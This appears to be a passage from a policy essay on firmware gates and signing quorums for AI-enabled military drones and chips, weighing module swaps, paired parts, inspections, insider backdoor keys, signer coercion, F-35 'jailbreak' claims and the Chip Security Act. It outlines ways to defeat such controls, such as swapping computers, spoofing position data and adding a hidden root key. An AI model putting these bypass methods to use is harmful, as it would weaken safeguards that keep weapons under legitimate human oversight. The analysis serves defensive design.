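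In the Tom's Hardware article *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*, NVIDIA said that Jetson Orin modules are consumer products for students, developers and startups, and that it doesn't sell them in Russia. It promised to cut off any distributor that broke US export controls. But TechSpot reports that the Finnish broadcaster Yle later found in customs records that more than 300 companies had sold at least $108 million of NVIDIA products to Russian buyers since the invasion. Most of the sellers appeared only once in the records, so cutting off one of them would achieve little. Customs records reviewed by the Kyiv Independent show Western chips reaching Russia mainly through traders registered in China and Hong Kong.

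The $108 million covers all kinds of NVIDIA hardware, so we can't tell from it how many Jetsons Russia has. Ukrainian intelligence estimates that Russia can't fully replace foreign parts with its own, according to Levytska in *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile*. Export controls that worked would therefore do some damage. The current controls have at most raised costs and caused delays, even though Russia is under some of the heaviest sanctions in the world. A general in a country without sanctions could order the same modules from an ordinary distributor.

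He also wouldn't need to remove a gate, because the modules in a distributor's warehouse don't have a customer's key in their fuses yet. Even the cheap ones are fast enough. NVIDIA gives the Orin Nano Super kit a peak of 67 trillion operations a second. At 10 billion operations per image, as before, the module could process 67 images a second at 1% of its peak speed. In September 2026, Downing reported in *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* that a Swedish startup had used this class of computer for drones that pick and bomb targets with no human input or outside communications.

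### The price of a swap

Suppose an army wants to replace the computers in *N* drones. If each new computer costs *p* and takes *t* hours to install, and *w* technicians work at the same time, the parts cost *Np* and the work takes *Nt*/*w* hours. For 10,000 drones, a $249 computer, half an hour for each installation and 50 technicians:

- the parts cost 10,000 × $249 = $2.49 million
- the work takes 10,000 × 0.5 / 50 = 100 hours.

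The $249 price is out of date. NVIDIA cut the Orin Nano developer kit, a module mounted on a board with connectors, from $499 to that price in December 2024. JetsonHacks' *August 2026 Newsletter* (2026) gives the new price as $399. An army would more likely buy bare modules in bulk, and Notebookcheck's *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%* lists the 8-gigabyte module at $399 too, up from $299. At that price, modules for 10,000 drones would cost $3.99 million, still less than 4% of the value of the NVIDIA hardware that Yle traced to Russia.

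The general needs only a hundred drones. The modules would cost him $39,900, and ten technicians could fit them in five hours. By the earlier estimate of four hours per drone, the same ten people would need a working week to break the gate with voltage disturbances. He therefore has little reason to attack the boot ROM, and making it ten times harder to break would make little difference to him.

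The sum leaves out most of the difficult work, however. The new computer has to exchange messages with the drone's flight controller, camera and weapon release in the formats they expect. The technicians can adapt the air force's control program if they have its source code, but may have to write a new one if they have only the finished file. The camera may need a different connector, new driver software and recalibration. A recognition model trained on infrared pictures won't work well with an ordinary camera.

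Then they have to test the result. A program that works on a bench can still crash a drone in a crosswind, and test flights are hard to hide on a base full of pilots. AI can help with the programming but perhaps less with the testing. JetsonHacks, whose writer has spent months building software for a small robot with AI assistants, reports that the assistants finished some tedious tasks in minutes but wrote "abysmal" tests.

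Suppose that porting and testing take 20 engineers six months, or about 20,000 hours. Installing the computers takes 5,000 hours for 10,000 drones and 50 hours for a hundred. Preparation therefore takes four times as much work as installation for the large fleet, and 400 times as much for the small one. The plot is also easiest to discover during preparation, because 20 engineers have to keep it secret for half a year. A general could do all of this by starting a year ahead, but not with only hours to act.

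### Parts that recognise one another

An obvious response is to make the rest of the drone reject a replacement computer. The designers could give the gated computer a secret key at the factory and store the matching public key in the flight controller, the motor controllers and the weapon release. At start-up, each of these parts would send the computer a random number to sign, and would refuse to work if the signature was wrong.

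The technicians could easily get around a check that runs only at start-up by leaving the old computer connected to answer the challenges, then switching the control wires to the new one. Every command therefore needs its own proof of origin. The paired parts could agree on a temporary secret key at start-up, and the computer could use it to attach a tag and a rising number to each command, much as in El-Hadedy's prototype. The motor controller would then ignore forged or repeated commands.

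Pairing should also work in the other direction, so that the gated computer accepts data only from its own receiver and camera. Otherwise, if the approved program allows strikes only near the border, the technicians could leave the computer in place and feed it a false position from a fake satellite receiver. Pairing would not protect against a transmitter that sends false satellite signals to the real receiver.

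The technicians can still replace the paired parts. The cost depends on the parts, and the V2U is a discouraging example. Hubina reports that its engine, satellite navigation module, servos and speed controllers were mostly Chinese-made, and ordinary shops sell parts like these. A specialised targeting sensor for an expensive missile would be much harder to replace.

The figures in the table are made up but plausible. Replacing the flight and motor controllers adds $300 and an hour and a half per drone, and replacing a specialised sensor adds $20,000 and eight hours. In each case, 50 technicians do the work.

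| What the technicians must replace | 10,000 drones | 100 drones |
|---|---|---|
| Computer only | $3.99 million, 100 hours | $39,900, 1 hour |
| Computer, flight controller and motor controllers | $6.99 million, 400 hours | $69,900, 4 hours |
| Computer and specialised sensor | $204 million, 1,700 hours | $2.04 million, 17 hours |

Pairing ordinary parts barely changes the cost of a swap for a hundred drones, though it adds to the porting work because technicians have to tune a new flight controller. Pairing the sensor makes a large swap very expensive, and the sensor supplier would probably ask why a buyer wanted a hundred more. The most extreme version is a lock that ruins the weapon if removed, an aim associated with the permissive action links on nuclear weapons.

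Repairs are a weak point because the air force needs a way to pair new parts with old drones when motors burn out or cameras break. If the repair depot can pair parts on its own, the general can order it to pair his ungated computers. The drone's other parts should therefore accept a new computer only if a quorum has signed its identity, even if a mechanic can replace a motor without the quorum's approval.

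Designers could also put a gate in several parts of the drone. The weapon release, for example, could have a small processor with its own secure boot, and check the quorum's approval of a mission itself instead of trusting the main computer. Replacing the main computer would then let the general fly the drone but not fire its weapon. To do both, he would have to replace both processors, so the parts would cost about as much as with pairing. The advantage is that one stolen key or one flaw in the main computer would no longer unlock the other parts. Petrie's thousands of security blocks don't have this advantage here, because they are all inside one chip and replacing it removes them all.

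A small drone that attacks by crashing into its target is the hardest case, because almost every part of it is cheap. Aarne and Petrie list as an open question how to integrate a flexHEG device with a weapon so that nobody could easily swap the device for an unrestricted chip during a war. They also ask how other states could verify this without learning too much about the weapon. Even a gate in the replacement chip might not help because, as they point out, a chip can hardly tell whether it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is carrying parcels or bombs.

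### Inspections and inventories

Even if a swap is cheap, the air force can still try to detect it by inspecting drones. Suppose the general has replaced the computers in 100 of his 1,000 drones, and inspectors from another service open 20 drones at random. The chance that they miss every altered drone is about 0.9²⁰, or 12%. If they open only five, the chance is 59%.

Inspectors have to look inside the aircraft, because a computer that has been removed from it can sit on a shelf, powered on, and keep sending accurate remote attestation reports about its own firmware. Labels are also unreliable. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US Congress cites an investigation by The Information into smugglers who knew that an inspection was coming, copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China, and attached them to other machines. An inspector should instead send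 a random number through the drone's own wiring, have the computer sign it, and check that the computer is physically there.

If 50 technicians can alter a hundred drones in an hour, the general can wait until the night before the coup, and an inspection the previous week will find nothing wrong with the aircraft. Inspectors might still find signs of preparation, such as unexplained test flights, modified cameras, or a store of modules that no approved programme needs. An inventory is more likely to expose a plan to convert 10,000 drones than one to convert a hundred, because a hundred modules would fit in a few boxes. Guarding the hangars may be more useful than either kind of inspection, provided that the general doesn't command the guards.

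CSET compared five ways to establish where an accelerator chip is: physical inspection, inspection by post, inspection by video, inventory software and electronic location checks. Feldgoise tells Tavenner that only physical inspections and one kind of electronic check were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. That electronic check measures how long a signal takes to travel from a trusted server to the chip and back. Since nothing travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away.

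CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the signal method. Feldgoise still recommends inspections as a follow-up, because the signal method has serious limitations. Either method would make it harder to secretly stockpile smuggled accelerators. But location checks don't help against the general, because his drones and spare modules are all in the country where they are supposed to be.

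### Fewer ungated chips

The remaining option is to make replacement computers scarce. Epoch AI notes that smuggled accelerators can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. If the same happened to Jetson modules, the parts would cost up to $8 million for 10,000 drones and about $80,000 for a hundred. Neither cost would deter someone who expected to take control of a country. A real shortage would be more effective than a high price, but it would have to cover every computer that can run a small recognition model, including phones.

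Aarne and Petrie mention a mild version for consumer chips. Governments could tax general-purpose designs, so that most manufacturers would sell chips that run only a limited range of software, as games consoles do. This would make new chips harder to misuse without inconveniencing most buyers. But they doubt that restrictions on consumer chips would be worthwhile, partly because recalling the ones people already own would be impractical.

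Limits are more promising for accelerators because a large project needs many of them. If a census and inspections left only 5,000 ungated chips within a plotter's reach, a training run that needs 1,000 GPUs for 100 days would still be possible, but a run ten times as large would take 200 days even if all 5,000 worked together perfectly. For a small drone, the air force would do better to spend the money guarding the hangars and on paired parts that the general can't buy in a shop.

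## Who controls the gate: manufacturers, governments and signers

The air force has to trust more people than the nine signers, because others make those paired parts and the drone's main computer and decide which keys the hardware accepts. Some of these other people can defeat the gate without any signatures. The signers may also be less independent than their number suggests.

### Getting around the signers

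The engineer who writes the ROM code could make it accept a secret tenth key. The key would be hard to explain if a reviewer found it, so a careful saboteur would leave a flaw that looked like a mistake. There is no sign that anyone at AMD deliberately left the fuse flaw that Shen and Qin used, but a deliberate flaw would look the same.

The factory receives the finished design as a set of files, and could change the circuit before printing it.

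Someone then has to burn the hash of the signers' public key into each chip's fuses. If the installer burned in a different hash, the drone would reject the next official release, exposing the fraud. But the Open Compute Project recommends leaving room for more than one root key, and a dishonest installer could add his own in an empty slot. The drone would still accept official releases, so nobody would notice anything in normal use.

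In each of these cases the general needs one accomplice, however many signatures a release requires.

### Nine signers and one minister

Suppose the defence minister wants the signers to approve a program without the three-officer rule, and that each signer has a one in ten chance of giving in. If they decide independently, the chance that at least five of the nine give in is about one in 1,100. But some of them may work for the minister and do as he says.

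| Signers who obey the minister | Others he still needs | Chance that he gets five signatures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 of 9 | 0.09% |
| 1 | 4 of 8 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 3 of 7 | 2.6% |
| 3 | 2 of 6 | 11% |
| 4 | 1 of 5 | 41% |
| 5 | None | 100% |

With four obedient signers, the minister is still one signer short of a quorum, but he succeeds about 460 times as often as with none. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and even the top row is probably too optimistic, because signers influence one another. A signer who hears that four colleagues have already signed may want to join the winning side, as soldiers do in Singh's theory of coups.

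A government can also move down the table by using its legal powers to dismiss signers, arrest them, or order them to sign under an emergency decree. The obvious protection is to choose signers from bodies that the minister doesn't run, such as a court, the legislature and the national audit office. A government with a large majority could eventually fill those bodies with its own supporters, but this happens in public and takes months or years, whereas Yoon's martial law lasted six hours.

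Signers can also fail together without being pressured. If all nine rely on the same false intelligence briefing about an armed uprising, they may honestly approve the wrong program. Five signers could also decide to take power themselves. They would still need somebody who commands the drones, so an air force shouldn't let its commanders be signers.

If a manufacturer signs firmware alone, a government that wants to influence signing has to pressure only that company. In autumn 2026, while Jensen Huang was briefly out as NVIDIA's chief executive, President Trump posted that Apple's Tim Cook should replace him, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that Trump also called Huang twice during that absence, and that Vice President Vance offered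 to have officials give NVIDIA's board assurances about Huang's return. These events did not concern firmware, but the White House evidently takes a close interest in who runs the only company that can sign firmware for most of the world's AI accelerators.

### How rivals could check a chip

Parties who distrust the designer, the factory and one another can check for cheating in several ways, but each covers only some of the steps between the design and the drone.

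The designer can publish the ROM code and the circuit, as OpenTitan does, so that every signer's institution can have its own experts search for a tenth key. The bugs that MacDonald and colleagues found in open designs suggest that these experts could still miss it. Publishing the design also doesn't prove that the factory built the air force's chips to match it.

Signers can check firmware by compiling the source code separately and comparing the resulting files, a method called reproducible builds. But if all nine use the same compiler, and somebody has altered it to insert a backdoor, their files will match and all contain the backdoor. Building the compiler with a second, unrelated compiler reduces this risk. Signers cannot check the chip this way because none of them can manufacture their own copy to compare with it.

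To check the chip, a laboratory can strip a sample layer by layer, photograph each layer under an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the design. This can also reveal altered boot code, because the contents of a ROM are often part of the printed circuit. A factory prints each layer using a mask, a kind of stencil reused for many chips. If the alteration is in the masks, every chip has it and one sample may be enough. A factory that altered only some chips would need extra masks, which are expensive for advanced chips, but sampling would then be much less reliable. For a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip, the laboratory would have to image about 30 chips if 10% of a large batch were altered, or about 300 if 1% were.

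Imaging destroys the sample, so nobody can image the chips that go into the drones. Some changes, such as a different chemical treatment of a few transistors, may not show up in pictures of the wiring. Checking every transistor of an H100 would be an enormous job. It would be more practical to put the gate in a small separate chip, made with an older process that prints larger features, and image that. The designers would then have to pair it securely with the main processor, or the technicians could bypass it. None of this reveals a key that somebody burns into a spare slot after the chip leaves the factory. Inspectors have to read the fuses of finished drones to find that.

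Once the drones are in service, a transparency log can expose a program that five signers have approved for the general, but the drones may have loaded it by the time anybody reads the entry. An air force would probably log only hashes to keep the code secret, so outsiders would learn that a new release existed but not what it did. A dishonest log operator could also show one list to the public and another to the drones, unless independent witnesses compared copies. Code that enters through a tenth key or a ROM flaw would not have to appear in the log.

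Aarne and Petrie's proposal for two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, avoids some of this work. But either bloc could lock the device by making its own processor give a wrong answer.

### The power to switch weapons off

The same problem affects any quorum. If a release needs *k* of *n* signatures, then *n* − *k* + 1 signers can block it by refusing. Raising the threshold from five of nine to seven of nine reduces the number of signers needed to block a release from five to three.

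Blocking a firmware release leaves the drones running the last approved version, but blocking usage licences eventually grounds them. If each licence needs signatures from seven of nine signers, any three can block it. An enemy could therefore ground an air force's drones by bribing, blackmailing or killing three signers. A supplier's government could do the same if it controlled three signers and ordered them to refuse.

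Buyers of the American F-35 fighter already have a similar worry. Trevithick (2026) explains in *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone* that almost every F-35 receives its software updates through ALIS, a cloud-based network that ODIN is gradually replacing. The network also delivers mission data, including details of enemy air defences that the aircraft uses to plan a safe route. Some countries, including the Netherlands, have restricted access to parts of the reprogramming work to protect national secrets, but the work still takes place in the United States under the US military and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin.

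In a podcast released on 14 February 2026, Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, said "you can jailbreak an F-35 just like an iPhone", though he admitted he should never say so. Jailbreaking a phone means getting round the maker's restrictions to run software the maker hasn't approved, so jailbreaking a gated weapon would mean breaking its gate.

Tuinman gave no details, and there are good reasons to doubt his claim. The Aviationist's *Dutch Defence Secretary Boldly Claims F-35 Software Could Be ‘Jailbroken’* (2026) notes that outsiders can't verify it, that the aircraft has over 8 million lines of source code, and that the Netherlands is not known to have had direct access to that code. Britain is better placed, because BAE Systems wrote parts of it. Trevithick thinks Tuinman may have been speaking figuratively. Tuinman was also reassuring the public about the Dutch air force's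 only fighter, which is a reason to discount the remark somewhat.

Even a successful jailbreak might not achieve much. The Dutch would have to produce their own mission data, and the United States could deny them later upgrades, which would keep the aircraft in its current configuration. They would still need spare parts, many of which come only from the United States. Trevithick calls the rumours of a hidden kill switch in the F-35 completely unsubstantiated, and argues that the United States wouldn't need one because the jets would soon be grounded without American parts and maintenance.

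Israel is the only country known to have negotiated an exemption from most of this. It may install its own software on its F-35s, operate them outside ALIS and ODIN, and carry out major maintenance itself. According to The Aviationist, the right to install software covers certain elements of the aircraft, so even Israel doesn't have complete control.

Withholding updates works slowly. Tuinman also said that the F-35 would still be better than other fighters without further updates. A usage licence would give the supplier much faster control, and a stock of spare parts couldn't soften the effect. Using that control would also hurt the supplier. The Aviationist expects that cutting off an ally could permanently damage foreign sales of American products, and Canada has already begun to review its order after disputes with Washington. But that risk restrains a government only as long as it cares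 about future sales.

Private suppliers can cause the same anxiety. Newsroom America mentions a dispute over Starshield, a SpaceX satellite network that Ukraine uses. President Zelenskyy says curbs on the network are hampering Ukraine's drone defences, while SpaceX denies slowing the network.

### Chip tracking and the kill-switch dispute

The Chip Security Act, the main American proposal for security mechanisms in AI chips, has a narrower purpose than a firmware gate. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among the backers of a matching House bill. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* presents the Act as an answer to smuggling, which the Commerce Department's export-control bureau lacks the resources to police.

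*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the Act that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips to verify whether anyone had diverted them. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or something physical, and regular audits at the customer's site would also count. The department might later require stronger mechanisms, but it would have two years to assess them and two more to require them. The original bill allowed only 180 days for the initial requirement. Rehman, who admits having no legal experience, suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines.

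In December 2026 the Act was close to becoming law as part of the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed it and two related bills on 3 December. One of these would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the other would restrict sales of chip-making equipment (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Faisal reported that the final text could appear within days. On 5 December one of the sponsors, Senator Jim Banks, was still urging the Senate to pass the measures (IANS, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*, 2026), so the details could still change.

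The chip industry was divided, at least in private. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, later told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had reacted differently in technical discussions with him. According to Newsroom America, he summarized their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". This is only Foster's account, and he co-sponsors the bill. NVIDIA put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment.

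NVIDIA's later actions make it more believable. On 30 November the company announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that shows where each GPU is. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that the tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), NVIDIA gave no start date for the requirement, and CSET puts the accuracy of signal-based location checks at about 20 miles at best. That is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, but such checks can't show who is using a chip, and they wouldn't reveal whether a ministry was planning a coup on its own servers.

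None of these measures requires a quorum. NVIDIA could comply with the Chip Security Act using firmware that it alone signs. Foster plans a bill in 2027 that would come closer to a gate by requiring a licence to operate an advanced GPU and a check before the chip could connect. In 2025 he told Reuters that he wanted to stop chips without a proper export licence from booting. If the US government alone issued the operating licences, the bill would create a hardware gate with a single signer, and many foreign buyers would see it as a kill switch.

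The public argument has mostly been about backdoors. In 2025 China accused NVIDIA of putting them in its chips (Schneier on Security, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, 2025). NVIDIA's slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." CAIS Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill explicitly forbids all three. The clause it cites says only that the Act may not be read as *requiring* them. That seems narrower than a ban, since a manufacturer could still add one voluntarily or under another law.

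Usage licences are much closer to a kill switch than a firmware gate, which isn't one in the usual sense. Foreign buyers have some reason to care about the difference, and about who signs. In written testimony to the Senate on 3 December, quoted by IANS, Huang said that "America's national security comes first," so a Dutch or Indian general would reasonably want at least one signer with a different priority.

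### Would a government accept a gate on its own forces?

A head of government has a reason to want a signing quorum for AI hardware, because coups often come from the army. The United States has used coded locks on nuclear weapons since the 1960s, so that officers who physically hold a weapon can't use it without a code from above. This precedent is only partial, because the president can still order a launch. A quorum that included judges and legislators would restrain the president too, and the president may well have to approve the quorum.

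An army that has watched computer makers leak their signing keys might also want five key holders for ordinary security, to protect itself from foreign hackers. A country that imports weapons could ask for the two-signature arrangement in the Open Compute Project's specification, so that its supplier couldn't change the software without its consent. The country couldn't change the software alone either, a restriction that already bothers F-35 buyers.

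The gate may have its best political chance when two parties expect to alternate in office and neither knows who will command the automated forces in ten years. Each would give up some freedom in return for protection from the other. The legislature could make the gate a condition of funding. The US Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and the chip measures show it is willing to attach technical requirements.

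The case against is also strong. Generals will object that an urgent software fix can't wait for a committee, and that signers may be dead or out of contact in a war. Intelligence agencies won't want judges' technical advisers reading weapon code. Rival states may decline to adopt the same restriction, and any government will worry that a foreign power could capture the signers and block its updates. A leader who hopes to rule without opposition would refuse because the gate is meant to limit that kind of power. Israel's arrangement suggests that a government with enough bargaining power will use it to reduce others' control over its weapons.

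Some of these objections weaken if the gate covers only new code and all the signers are domestic. A hostile or unreachable quorum could then block software updates but couldn't ground the fleet, and no foreign government would hold a share. Short licences could be limited to machines used for domestic policing, since shutting those down doesn't leave the borders undefended. A government might accept this arrangement before it has an automated army. A president who already commands a thousand ungated drones has far less reason to agree, so the legislature's best opportunity to require a gate is probably the contract for the first drones.
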